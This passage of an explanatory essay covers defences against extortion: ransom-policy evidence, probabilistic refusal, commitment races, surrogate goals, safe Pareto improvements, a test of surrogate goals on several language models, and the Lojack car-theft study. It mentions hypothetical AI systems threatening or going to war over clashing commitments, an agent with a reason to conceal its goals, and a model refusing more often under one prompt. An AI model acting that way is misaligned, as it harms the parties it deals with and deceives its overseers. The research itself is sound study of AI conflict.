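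Other research finds no sign that refusing protects a country's citizens. Jenkins counts 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the firmest policies against paying, head the list. This doesn't show that refusing fails. More Americans may have been within kidnappers' reach, and the American total might have been even higher if their government had paid. A 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages.

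One explanation is that kidnappers often seize whoever is available and learn the victim's nationality afterwards, so in those cases a government's policy can't influence whom they take. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. He also finds that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on ransoms does. Uruguay, for example, refused concessions, but kidnappings continued there until the authorities suppressed the guerrillas.

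### What a failed refusal costs

When a refusal fails to deter a threat, the target suffers the threatened harm in full, unless a backup or a surrogate goal has already made it less serious. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins summarises, found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 32% of their British ones, but only 12% of those from other Western countries. New America found that hostage deaths rose after France moved towards refusing concessions in 2010.

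Suppose, using the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues, that a country which makes concessions has 187 citizens kidnapped for every 100 it would have if it refused. If kidnappers killed 12% of the 187, about 22 would die, compared with 47 if they killed 47% of the 100. By this rough calculation, more of the country's own hostages die if it refuses than if it makes concessions.

The calculation is probably too harsh on refusal. Jenkins points out that jihadists' hostility towards the United States may explain much of the difference in death rates. Ransoms also pay for weapons that kill people who were never hostages. But the calculation shows that refusing is justified only if the number of threats falls enough to make up for the greater harm each remaining threat does.

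### Refusing with a chosen probability

Bob may be able to deter Alice without refusing every time. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a policy based on an idea by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post starts with an ultimatum game over $10. If $5 each is fair and the proposer, who would keep $6, offers only $4, the other player accepts slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then averages just under $5 and gains nothing by being unfair.

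Suppose Alice always presses when Bob refuses. For a demand of D dollars, the break-even probability is then

500/(D + 500).

Bob can therefore give in with a probability just under this limit, and no demand will make Alice a profit. The last column assumes that she threatens him anyway:

| Alice demands | Bob gives in with a probability just under | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.50 | $5,250 |
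| $1,000 | 0.33 | $7,000 |
| $4,500 | 0.10 | $9,450 |
| $9,500 | 0.05 | $9,975 |

If he always refused, he would lose $10,000 each time. The policy saves him a useful amount when the demand is small and very little when it is large. It works best against a threatener who has a lot to lose. If Bob had the counterthreat that raises Alice's cost to $2,500, he could give in to a $1,000 demand up to 71% of the time without making her threat profitable.

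At the limit, though, Alice expects to lose only pennies by threatening him, so a small mistake on either side could tempt her. Bob might choose 25% instead of 33% for a $1,000 demand, which would cost her $125 on average. The policy also depends on the following conditions:

- Bob must know what pressing costs Alice. If it really costs her $100, the limit for a $1,000 demand is 9%, and a Bob who pays a third of the time gives her an average profit of $267. The post advises refusing outright if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs.
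- Alice must be able to see the policy and believe it. Once she has threatened him, Bob would rather pay than obey a die that tells him to refuse, so he has to hand the draw to someone else or make it in public.
- Alice must carry out refused threats. If she does so only half the time, the limit for $1,000 falls to 20%. Against a pure bluffer, Bob needs a penalty for the threat itself, such as reporting it to the police.
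- Bob must draw only once. If he drew again each time Alice repeated her $1,000 demand, she would have a 70% chance of success within three attempts.

A ransomware gang might discover a policy like this without reading any announcement. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) describes how a gang could vary its ransom and track how many victims pay. Suppose 40% pay $300 and handling each payment costs the gang $10, so it earns an average of $116 per victim. Raising the ransom to $350 would increase that average to $119 if 35% still paid, but reduce it to $102 if only 30% did.

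If the number of people willing to pay falls steadily as the ransom rises, the most profitable ransom is one that more than half the victims refuse. A gang may therefore plan for most victims to refuse. It also loses almost nothing by leaving a victim's files locked, so the limit in Bob's formula is close to zero. A ransomware victim who wanted to deter future attacks would have to refuse nearly every time.

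### When both sides commit first

If a commitment works best when it comes first, each side has a reason to commit before the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a commitment race. He considers agents who care only about consequences, not about who started a quarrel. They threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to threats that look credible, so whoever commits first can control what the other does.

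His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Suppose Bob is sure that Alice will commit to her $1,000 threat if he does nothing, but he can't tell whether she already has. Waiting costs him $1,000. Committing to refuse costs him nothing if he does it before she commits and $10,000 if he does it after, so he should do it only if the chance that she has already committed is below 10%.

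Hurrying also means committing before thinking the matter through. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, so each later regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

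Alice can also try to escape Bob's commitment by not finding out about it. She might leave his letters unopened, or send a messenger who has no authority to discuss terms. If she then commits to pressing, Bob's promise can't deter her. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends that he treat her exactly as he would a threatener who listens, because paying people who refused to listen would give everyone a reason to stop listening.

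Under this rule, Bob should refuse only if somebody created the danger because they expected him to give in. He should still get out of the way of a falling boulder, since nobody dropped it to influence him. He should also pay his mortgage, because the bank would repossess the house for its own benefit and not just to frighten him. These cases are hard to tell apart when a threatener has tried to make a threat look like a danger that wasn't meant to influence him.

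*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents avoid races by not trying to predict each other until they had committed themselves. Its author withdrew that claim within days, after finding a possibly fatal flaw, but still hoped to keep a small clash between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Another approach is to require a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so both sides can see a clash coming and back down, though they might then race to be the last to do so.

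### Agents who can read each other

If Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's source code, neither can bluff or hide a commitment. Researchers have found a way for such programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but Baumann sees no obvious solution for extortion.

| | Bob refuses whatever Alice's code is | Bob pays if Alice's code would press |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens and presses whatever Bob's code is** | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
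| **Alice threatens only if Bob's code would pay** | Both keep $10,000 | Each waits to see what the other does |

If Bob's program refuses unconditionally, Alice does best with a program that adapts to his, and the same is true for Bob if Alice's program threatens unconditionally. Each wants the other to be the one who adapts, so this is Chicken again. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* makes the same objection to its claim that threatening a suitably rational agent is never a good idea. Any reason for the target to ignore the threatener's strategy is also a reason for the threatener to ignore the target's.

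The answer also depends on how the programs make decisions. Suppose that once Alice threatens Bob, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000. Alice predicts whether Bob would pay, threatens him only if she thinks he would, and always carries out the threat if he refuses. If her predictions are right 95% of the time, being someone who pays costs Bob an average of $950. Being someone who refuses costs him an average of $500, because she threatens him by mistake one time in 20. Refusing is the better policy if she is right more than 91% of the time. But once she has threatened him, he loses less by paying.

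An agent who follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. If Bob follows it, he pays, because refusing can't undo a threat Alice has already made. But if Alice follows it, she may be unable to commit to carrying out her threat, in which case Bob can ignore it.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news. Baumann notes that such an agent may refuse if refusing makes it likely enough that nobody threatened him. If Bob already knows about Alice's threat, his refusal can't be evidence that she never made it, but it can still be good news about other threateners who have made predictions about him.

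An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before he learned anything about his situation. If Alice's predictions are good enough, an updateless Bob refuses even when she is ready to press the button. He might also ignore any evidence that makes her threat more credible. An updateless Alice might decide never to extort anyone, because before she knew who would hold the button, she was as likely to be the target as the threatener. This reasoning holds only if her decision is closely linked to the decisions of others like her.

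Updatelessness doesn't settle who wins, because Alice could also adopt a policy of pressing Bob regardless of what she learns about him. Targets may have an advantage because they can cooperate with one another, but threateners may have other advantages. Whichever side is worse at predicting the other may also have an advantage. If an AI system can read a human's intentions perfectly but the human can't read the system's, the human can make a commitment that the system is sure to see, but the system can't make one that the human can check.

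## Doing research on extortion

Baumann's fifth and last preparation is to do research on extortion. Several of the defences described so far can make things worse. A counterthreat may start a fight, and a commitment to refuse ruins Bob if Alice has already bound herself. Bob can easily reverse some mistakes, but he may be unable to undo a binding commitment, so he should learn what he can before making one.

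Suppose there is a 20% chance that Alice has already committed to her $1,000 threat, and Bob is sure she will commit if he does nothing. If he commits to refuse without finding out whether she has, he loses $10,000 one time in five, or $2,000 on average. If he makes no commitment, he pays her $1,000. If he could find out first, he would pay if she had already committed and commit to refuse if she hadn't. That would cost him $200 on average, so the information is worth up to $800 to him.

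When one potential target does research on extortion, others can often use the findings. Each target is therefore tempted to leave the research to someone else, as with other measures against extortion.

### What researchers still need to find out

In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann lists questions he thinks people should work on. He is mainly concerned with threats that could lead to extremely bad futures, including those made by advanced AI systems, but many of his questions also matter to someone like Bob.

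Some research questions are theoretical. Researchers can model a threat as a game of Chicken or as a bargaining problem, and it isn't clear which would better predict what advanced AI systems do. Baumann also asks how threateners choose the size of a threat, what changes when there are many threateners and targets, and when a commitment to refuse works. If Alice and Bob could predict each other perfectly, Alice would threaten Bob only if he was going to give in, so it seems that nobody would carry out a threat. Baumann asks whether there could be exceptions, and how likely real agents are to predict each other that well.

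A second group of questions is about which threats are most likely and most harmful. Baumann asks how much of the expected harm comes from extortion and how much from retaliation, and whether humans or AI systems will make the worst threats. The answers affect which defences are worth preparing, since a promise never to give in, for example, does nothing against someone who wants revenge and makes no demand.

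Baumann raises the practical question of how to make sure the law still punishes threateners if powerful AI changes the world radically. He also asks whether anyone could check that a person isn't under threat before letting her transfer money. Italy tried crudely to block transfers made under threat by freezing kidnap victims' assets. Baumann also asks whether more research is the right priority, or whether people should concentrate on finding practical measures.

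Baumann considers surrogate goals one of the most promising approaches. They may also be easier to work on than broad changes in law or public attitudes, because the problem is more specific.

### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives to an agent acting for him, so that people threaten that goal instead of anything he cares about. Baumann describes the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* and credits the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld with suggesting it.

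*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, who has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and could threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business if he stays. Before she makes any threat, Bob tells his agent to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it would treat a threat to spend $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success.

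Suppose Bob's departure would be worth $300 to Alice and cost him $300, and the advertisements would cost him $1,000. His agent gives in to either threat 40% of the time, and Alice always carries out the threat when the agent refuses.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | Alice gains $300, Bob loses $300 | Alice gains $300, Bob loses $300 |
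| The agent refuses | Alice loses $100, Bob loses $1,000 | Alice loses $100, Bob loses nothing |
| On average | Alice gains $60, Bob loses $720 | Alice gains $60, Bob loses $120 |

Alice loses nothing by switching. With either threat, her gain ratio is 3 and she needs a 25% chance of success. Bob leaves the market as often as before, but he avoids the $600 of damage that the advertisements would have done on average. A backup also reduces the harm, but it makes its owner less willing to pay, an effect that a surrogate goal is meant to avoid.

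A commitment to refuse, by contrast, helps the target at the threatener's expense. If Bob's agent never gave in, Alice would lose $100 by threatening him, and her average gain would fall from $60 to nothing. She would therefore have a reason to stop him from committing. Baumann worries that threateners might punish people for adopting such defences by harming what those people really care about. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying anything that hurts threateners, because the surrogate would then deflect the punishment too.

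With a surrogate goal, Bob also does not need to work out how strong Alice's position is. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if he instead offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would first have to estimate what she could expect to gain by threatening him.

Because the two threats are worth the same to Alice, she might still choose the advertisements. Bob could have his agent give in to advertising threats slightly less often, but this would change how it responds to a real threat if Alice ignored the surrogate goal. Alternatively, the agent could treat a threat to burn $95 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Alice would then have a reason to switch, and the chance of success she needed would fall only from 25% to 24%. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, suggests that a discount like this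 could compensate threateners for the risk that the agent won't respond as promised.

### Choosing a surrogate goal

In Baumann's example, someone who fears for her life adopts a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the wish wouldn't distract her from her other goals. Humans would struggle to adopt a goal like this deliberately, and Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for AI systems. He mentions anger at flag burning as a possible human case, since the flag stands in for the country, but considers this debatable.

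Preventing murder would be a poor choice of goal, because Alice could threaten both it and the original goal with a single death threat. Even if the goals are unrelated, she may threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann's remedy is to have the agent care more about larger spheres, so that Alice can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere instead.

The surrogate threat should also be about as attractive to the threatener as the original one. Making spheres is legal, unlike making death threats, so switching could make extortion safer for Alice and encourage her to do more of it. In the advertising example, suppose the advertisements would also bring her legal costs of $50 on average. Carrying out that threat would then cost her $150, so Bob's agent should give equal weight only to a threat to burn $150. Costs also change over time, and better mining could, for example, make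 platinum spheres cheap. Baumann therefore suggests that an agent might choose its surrogate goal by a rule that takes circumstances into account.

This is harder for groups, because a threat to kill someone puts pressure on her whole family. If each relative had adopted a different surrogate goal, only the death threat would let Alice pressure all of them at once. If they had all adopted the same one, those who cared less about the victim might end up paying because of threats that would never have affected them before.

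The surrogate goal also has to last. An agent that has come to dread platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself from threats about them, either by dropping the goal or by adopting another surrogate. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this made the idea fail. Baumann thinks an agent might avoid the problem by committing to keep its new goals, though he admits it isn't clear how to implement this.

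### Getting the threatener to switch

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent will respond. She knows Bob cares about his shop's reputation because he spends money on it. But his agent shouldn't waste money preventing strangers from burning their own money, so she never sees any sign that it cares. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this conflict between making a surrogate goal believable and keeping it from interfering with other goals. Bob could accept some waste in order to convince her, but where possible, it's better to let her inspect how the agent works.

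Bob should announce the surrogate goal before he gives it to his agent. Once the agent has the goal, it has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who knows about it can use it to make threats. If Alice doesn't believe the announcement, she will still threaten Bob's business, and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding way to win trust, using commitments that the other side can check afterward.

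Alice also knows more than Bob about her own costs. If she owns a newspaper, she might be able to run $100 worth of advertisements for $60, and she would then rather threaten to run them than threaten to burn $100. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models what Bob gains and loses by making the surrogate threat cheaper for Alice.

In the model, Alice picks whichever threat would cost her less to carry out. Baumann assumes the two sides divide the gains from avoiding a fight according to a standard bargaining rule. If her threat is fully credible, every $2 she saves by switching to the cheaper threat lets her demand $1 more.

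To put figures on this, suppose that the advertisements would cost Alice $100 on average, and that Bob's uncertainty about the cost of either threat has a standard deviation of $20, so that his estimate is usually within $20 of the truth. The advertisements would do $1,000 of damage, and there is a 60% chance that she has to carry out her threat. Baumann's formulas then give these results:

| Average cost of the surrogate threat to Alice | Chance that she switches to it | Average harm Bob avoids | Average extra amount he pays |
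|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $300 | $6 |
| $80 | 76% | $456 | $12 |
| $60 | 92% | $553 | $21 |
| $40 | 98% | $590 | $30 |

Bob can't have both a high chance of deflecting the threat and a bargaining loss close to zero. Here the harm is large enough to justify a generous discount. But if his agent gave in 99% of the time, Alice would rarely carry out a threat, so the $100 surrogate would prevent only about $5 of harm on average and cost Bob $6. The cheaper ones would do worse.

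A third problem is that Alice may be unsure how much a surrogate threat would get her. Suppose that threatening to advertise would reliably bring her $300, while threatening to burn money has an even chance of bringing her $600 or nothing. If she needs $300 for the rent, she will threaten to advertise, even though the two threats are worth the same on average.

*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) gives an example of a threatener who does very badly if her target turns out to be almost invulnerable, but gains little from extreme vulnerability. If she knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, but her estimate for the surrogate could easily be 2.7 times too high or too low, Baumann's formula implies that her middle estimate for the surrogate must be 65% higher than the original goal's vulnerability before she will threaten the surrogate instead. If her estimate could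 easily be wrong by a factor of seven, it must be more than six times as high. The same uncertainty could attract a threatener who likes to gamble, and Baumann doesn't know how often threateners would be cautious in practice.

### Whether the target would stay as willing to pay

Bob has a reason to cheat. Burning Alice's money doesn't harm him, so once she has switched, he would like his agent to refuse every time. Alice won't switch if she expects this.

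The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, whose objection the Center on Long-Term Risk cites, uses the example of bandits robbing caravans to illustrate the problem. Suppose caravans promise to respond to unarmed bandits exactly as they respond to armed ones, and most bandits leave their weapons at home. A caravan that gives in makes $3 against armed bandits and $4 against unarmed ones. One that resists loses $2 against armed bandits but makes $9 against unarmed ones.

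Resisting therefore pays better once more than half of the bandits are unarmed. Merchants don't have to notice this, because those whose caravans happen to resist will earn more and gradually replace the others, until the bandits find that only weapons work. Kovařík still expects surrogate goals to work in some settings and fail in others, with much the same limits as the contracts and informal restraint people already use.

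Oesterheld replied that people who work on surrogate goals already knew about this condition, and that some situations meet it quite easily. For example, if an agent changes its own goals, the new goals will guide everything it does afterwards. Two people in a dispute could also send lawyers and sign a contract that pays the lawyers according to how well they do, with burned money counting as a real loss. If a client then asked his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would earn more by ignoring him.

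Oesterheld admits that a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer, but he doubts that people can easily tell how aggressive lawyers are, and thinks a client might just hire their usual lawyer. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. Both agree that it would be a problem if someone planned to rely on a surrogate goal in 20 years and changed their other decisions in the meantime because of that plan.

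Much of the disagreement is about whether Bob can commit to giving in as often as he would have if nobody had invented surrogate goals. That rate is fairly clear for a single threat to an agent he has already built, but it would be hard to determine in a world that had used surrogate goals for decades.

The order in which Bob makes his decisions may help. If he sets his agent's bargaining policy first, he does so knowing that the threats will be harmless to him. If he instead gives the agent the surrogate goal first and lets it choose the policy, the agent makes that choice knowing that the threats could harm something it values. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

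### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) generalises surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements. Several players each send a representative to play a game. Beforehand, the players can agree to rule out some moves and to have their representatives value the outcomes differently. The agreement is safe if it leaves every player at least as well off however the representatives would have played the original game, so the players don't have to agree on who would have won. The argument relies on the representatives never choosing a move that is always worse than another, and on their playing two games the same way if the games differ only in how the moves are labelled and the payoffs are scaled.

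*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this could work in the game of Chicken. Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of driving at the other. They then reveal their answers and do what a binding contract prescribes.

| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
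|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the choice between daring and swerving is the same as before, and both drivers should write down what they would have done anyway. If both write "dare", then under the contract they crash only five times in twelve and swerve the rest of the time. The other improvements come from a move that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it on her own, but under the contract the first driver pays her enough to make it worthwhile.

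In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made these improvements considerably more common and larger. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to an outsider who can choose which game two other people play.

Another version doesn't change anyone's goals. Two agents bargain as they would have anyway, but agree that if bargaining fails, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a possible historical precedent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this approach renegotiation. Agents may still disagree about which improvement to adopt, since different improvements may favour different agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports a proof that they can overcome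 this problem under certain assumptions, including some about how each expects the other to treat agents that don't take part.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which people then checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

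The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer models may behave differently. The researchers gave each scenario to a model 20 times to estimate how often it would advise giving in. In early trials, some models never gave in, and strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to rewrite the basic instructions before the main tests, so the results don't show how the models would respond to threats without the rewritten instructions.

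They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, so that it learns to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **The three-step method** asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and then respond to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know when it responds that the real threat was harmless.
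- **The three-step method with a trained translator** adds fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

The main test was whether a model gave in to surrogate threats as often as it had originally given in to ordinary ones. The researchers averaged the squared difference between the two rates, so a score of 0.001 means a gap of about three percentage points. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, to see whether the models had started caring about burning money in general.

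| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in decisions when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. With this method, the model handles a request in the usual way unless it detects a surrogate threat. Neither this method nor fine-tuning noticeably changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, and both had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of those tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often,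 but GPT-4's scores didn't fall.

The comparison is uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model also refused to rewrite many of the threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experiment tested only the target's side, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models could also do nothing but give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones. To treat the two threats alike, the agent would need an equivalent response to burning money, and it's hard to say what that would be.

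### How research can backfire

Threateners can also use much of the research on extortion. Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the worst threat a target might face, which a threatener can use to choose what to threaten. Research on how ransomware victims decide whether to pay can help a gang set its ransoms. A potential target may therefore prefer to share some findings only with people she trusts.

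Surrogate goals are safer to publish because they aren't meant to leave threateners worse off. Baumann even thinks threateners might one day explain the idea to their targets, presumably in return for slightly better terms.

Bob can also make himself easier to threaten by learning to predict Alice. Suppose she could bind herself to press her button, but he can't tell whether she has, and he would refuse to pay either way. Binding herself would then only expose her to a $500 loss. If he studies her until he can always tell, her threat becomes worth making, because she knows that he will notice when she binds herself and that paying $1,000 will then be his best option.

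Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a similar risk for AI systems that can read each other's code. Transparency may make aggressive commitments more believable and so more attractive. But it also lets the systems check each other's promises to cooperate, and many safe Pareto improvements depend on such checks. Bob could protect himself by committing to refuse before he studies Alice, but then he would commit without the knowledge he hoped to gain.

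Research also takes time, and Alice may bind herself while Bob is still investigating. In the earlier example, there was a 20% chance that she had already done so, and finding out would have saved him $800. If there is also a 50% chance that an Alice who hasn't yet committed will do so during his investigation, he will pay her 60% of the time, and the investigation will save him only $400. He should still do it if it costs less than that.

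If the chance that she has already committed is only 5%, he does better to commit immediately. That would cost him $500 on average, while investigating would cost him $525 plus the price of the research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk sees the same conflict in its own work on AI. It worries that AI systems or their developers will hastily make crude commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later. But it also thinks waiting too long could be a mistake, because an agent that commits second may have lost the chance to give the other side a reason to cooperate.

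It therefore plans to look for easy ways to keep open the option of adopting surrogate goals while research continues. In one of its examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to keep it from acquiring bad ones. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval only when it had no way to consult a human.

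## Choosing a mix of preparations

Bob can't afford every preparation that might help him. He has to decide how much to spend, which measures to combine and which to start with.

### How much to spend

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, model people who divide their resources between producing goods, buying weapons to take other people's, and building fortifications to protect their own. They focus on a possible "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on weapons and all property is secure.

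A simplified example shows how this can happen. Bob has $10,000 and spends some of it on fortifications. A raider sees them and decides how much to spend on weapons. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, give a standard formula for conflicts, in which each side's chance of winning is its own effort divided by the total effort. Here we can treat that chance as the share of Bob's remaining money that each side gets. Suppose a dollar of weapons is only a quarter as effective as a dollar of fortifications. If Bob spends h and the raider spends g, Bob keeps a share of

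h/(h + 0.25g).

The raider spends whatever earns him the most:

| Bob spends on fortifications | Raider spends on weapons | Raider takes | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Almost nothing | $10,000 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $8,000 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bob does best by spending $2,000. At that point, even the first dollar the raider spent on weapons would bring in no more than a dollar, so he stays at home and Bob gains nothing by spending more.

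Complete security isn't always worth its price. If a dollar of weapons were four times as effective as a dollar of fortifications, Bob would have to spend $8,000 to keep the raider away, leaving him $2,000. He would do better to spend $5,000 and lose half the rest, ending with $2,500.

The same is true if the raider is poor. Suppose weapons are again the weaker side, but the raider has only $100 to spend. Bob can spend $475, lose 5% of what remains, and end with about $9,050. That is over $1,000 more than he would have if he paid for complete security.

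Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, find a similar pattern in a model of two families over many generations. While the predatory family is much poorer than its prey, the prey tolerates the theft. As the predators grow richer relative to the prey, the prey's property becomes less secure, until one generation of the prey builds enough fortifications to deter them. Deterrence takes a lot of resources, and the generations that choose it build up productive capital more slowly than those just before them. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, describe a case in which everyone's consumption is highest when the privileged tolerate some predation.

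Unlike a raider, who takes goods by force, an extortionist needs the target to hand them over. But Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that peaceful settlements also depend on what would happen in a fight, so fortifications can reduce what Bob has to pay even if nobody attacks him. Tolerating extortion is riskier than tolerating small thefts because a target who pays may attract further demands.

### Which measures help or hinder each other

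| Measures | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and a commitment to refuse | Help | Refusing costs the target less, so a threatener has more reason to believe she will do it |
| Backups and a counterthreat | Help | Backups make up for the extra harm the target suffers by retaliating |
| A coalition and a counterthreat | Help | A weapon that a group can use only under agreed rules looks less aggressive than a private one |
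| A surrogate goal and a commitment to refuse | Help, if the surrogate goal comes first | If a threatener punishes the refusal, the surrogate goal can deflect the punishment |
| A counterthreat and a cooperative reputation | Hinder | Trading partners may fear that the weapon is for use against them |
| Unusable resources and a counterthreat or coalition | Hinder | The target has no money to pay for retaliation or to support other members |
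| Unusable resources and a cooperative reputation | Hinder | The target has less to trade with |

Two partial measures can sometimes do together what neither could do alone. Suppose backups would cut the harm from Alice's button to $4,000. Under Baumann's conditions, she could still make workable demands between $500 and $2,000. If Bob instead bought the button that destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, her workable demands would be between $2,500 and $5,500.

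If Bob had both measures, she would have to demand more than the $2,500 she stood to lose but less than half of his possible loss. That loss would now be $5,000, and half of it is $2,500, so no demand would work. Either measure alone would have to be much stronger to rule out every demand.

Bob can also reduce the conflicts in the table. If a coalition holds the counterthreat, his customers can deal with an unarmed merchant. And he can keep enough cash to pay his share of the coalition's costs.

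### Visible and hidden precautions

A visible precaution may send a threatener to someone else, as attackers in the ransomware model moved to the group with more to lose. If threateners can't tell who has taken a precaution, they have to be wary of everyone.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied this using Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, the police switch on the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so having one doesn't make a thief less likely to choose that car. Any fall in theft therefore benefits all car owners in the area.

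The company needed the cooperation of local police, so it entered one market at a time, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. This let Ayres and Levitt compare cities with and without the device. Their data, described in the University of Notre Dame's teaching slides *Lojack*, cover 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and include local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

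Car theft fell sharply where the device was available, while other crimes hardly changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives these figures:

- Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall.
- The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.
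- Every three devices in central cities prevented about one theft a year.
- Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after the device arrived.

The declines in individual cities may have other causes too, because crime rates were changing rapidly at the time. The comparison between cities is better evidence, although the company didn't choose its markets at random.

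The device had a large effect even though only about 2% of cars had it five years after it reached an area. One explanation is that many thieves sell to "chop shops", which strip stolen cars for parts, and a signal from one car can lead the police to the whole operation. If 3% of cars have the device, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car that has it, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance. In Los Angeles, the device helped the police break up 53 chop shops.

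When thieves know which cars have the device, though, they may steal others instead. In Mexico, Ford installed it in certain models in four states and advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, a reduction of about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, offsetting 18% of that reduction. He found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models.

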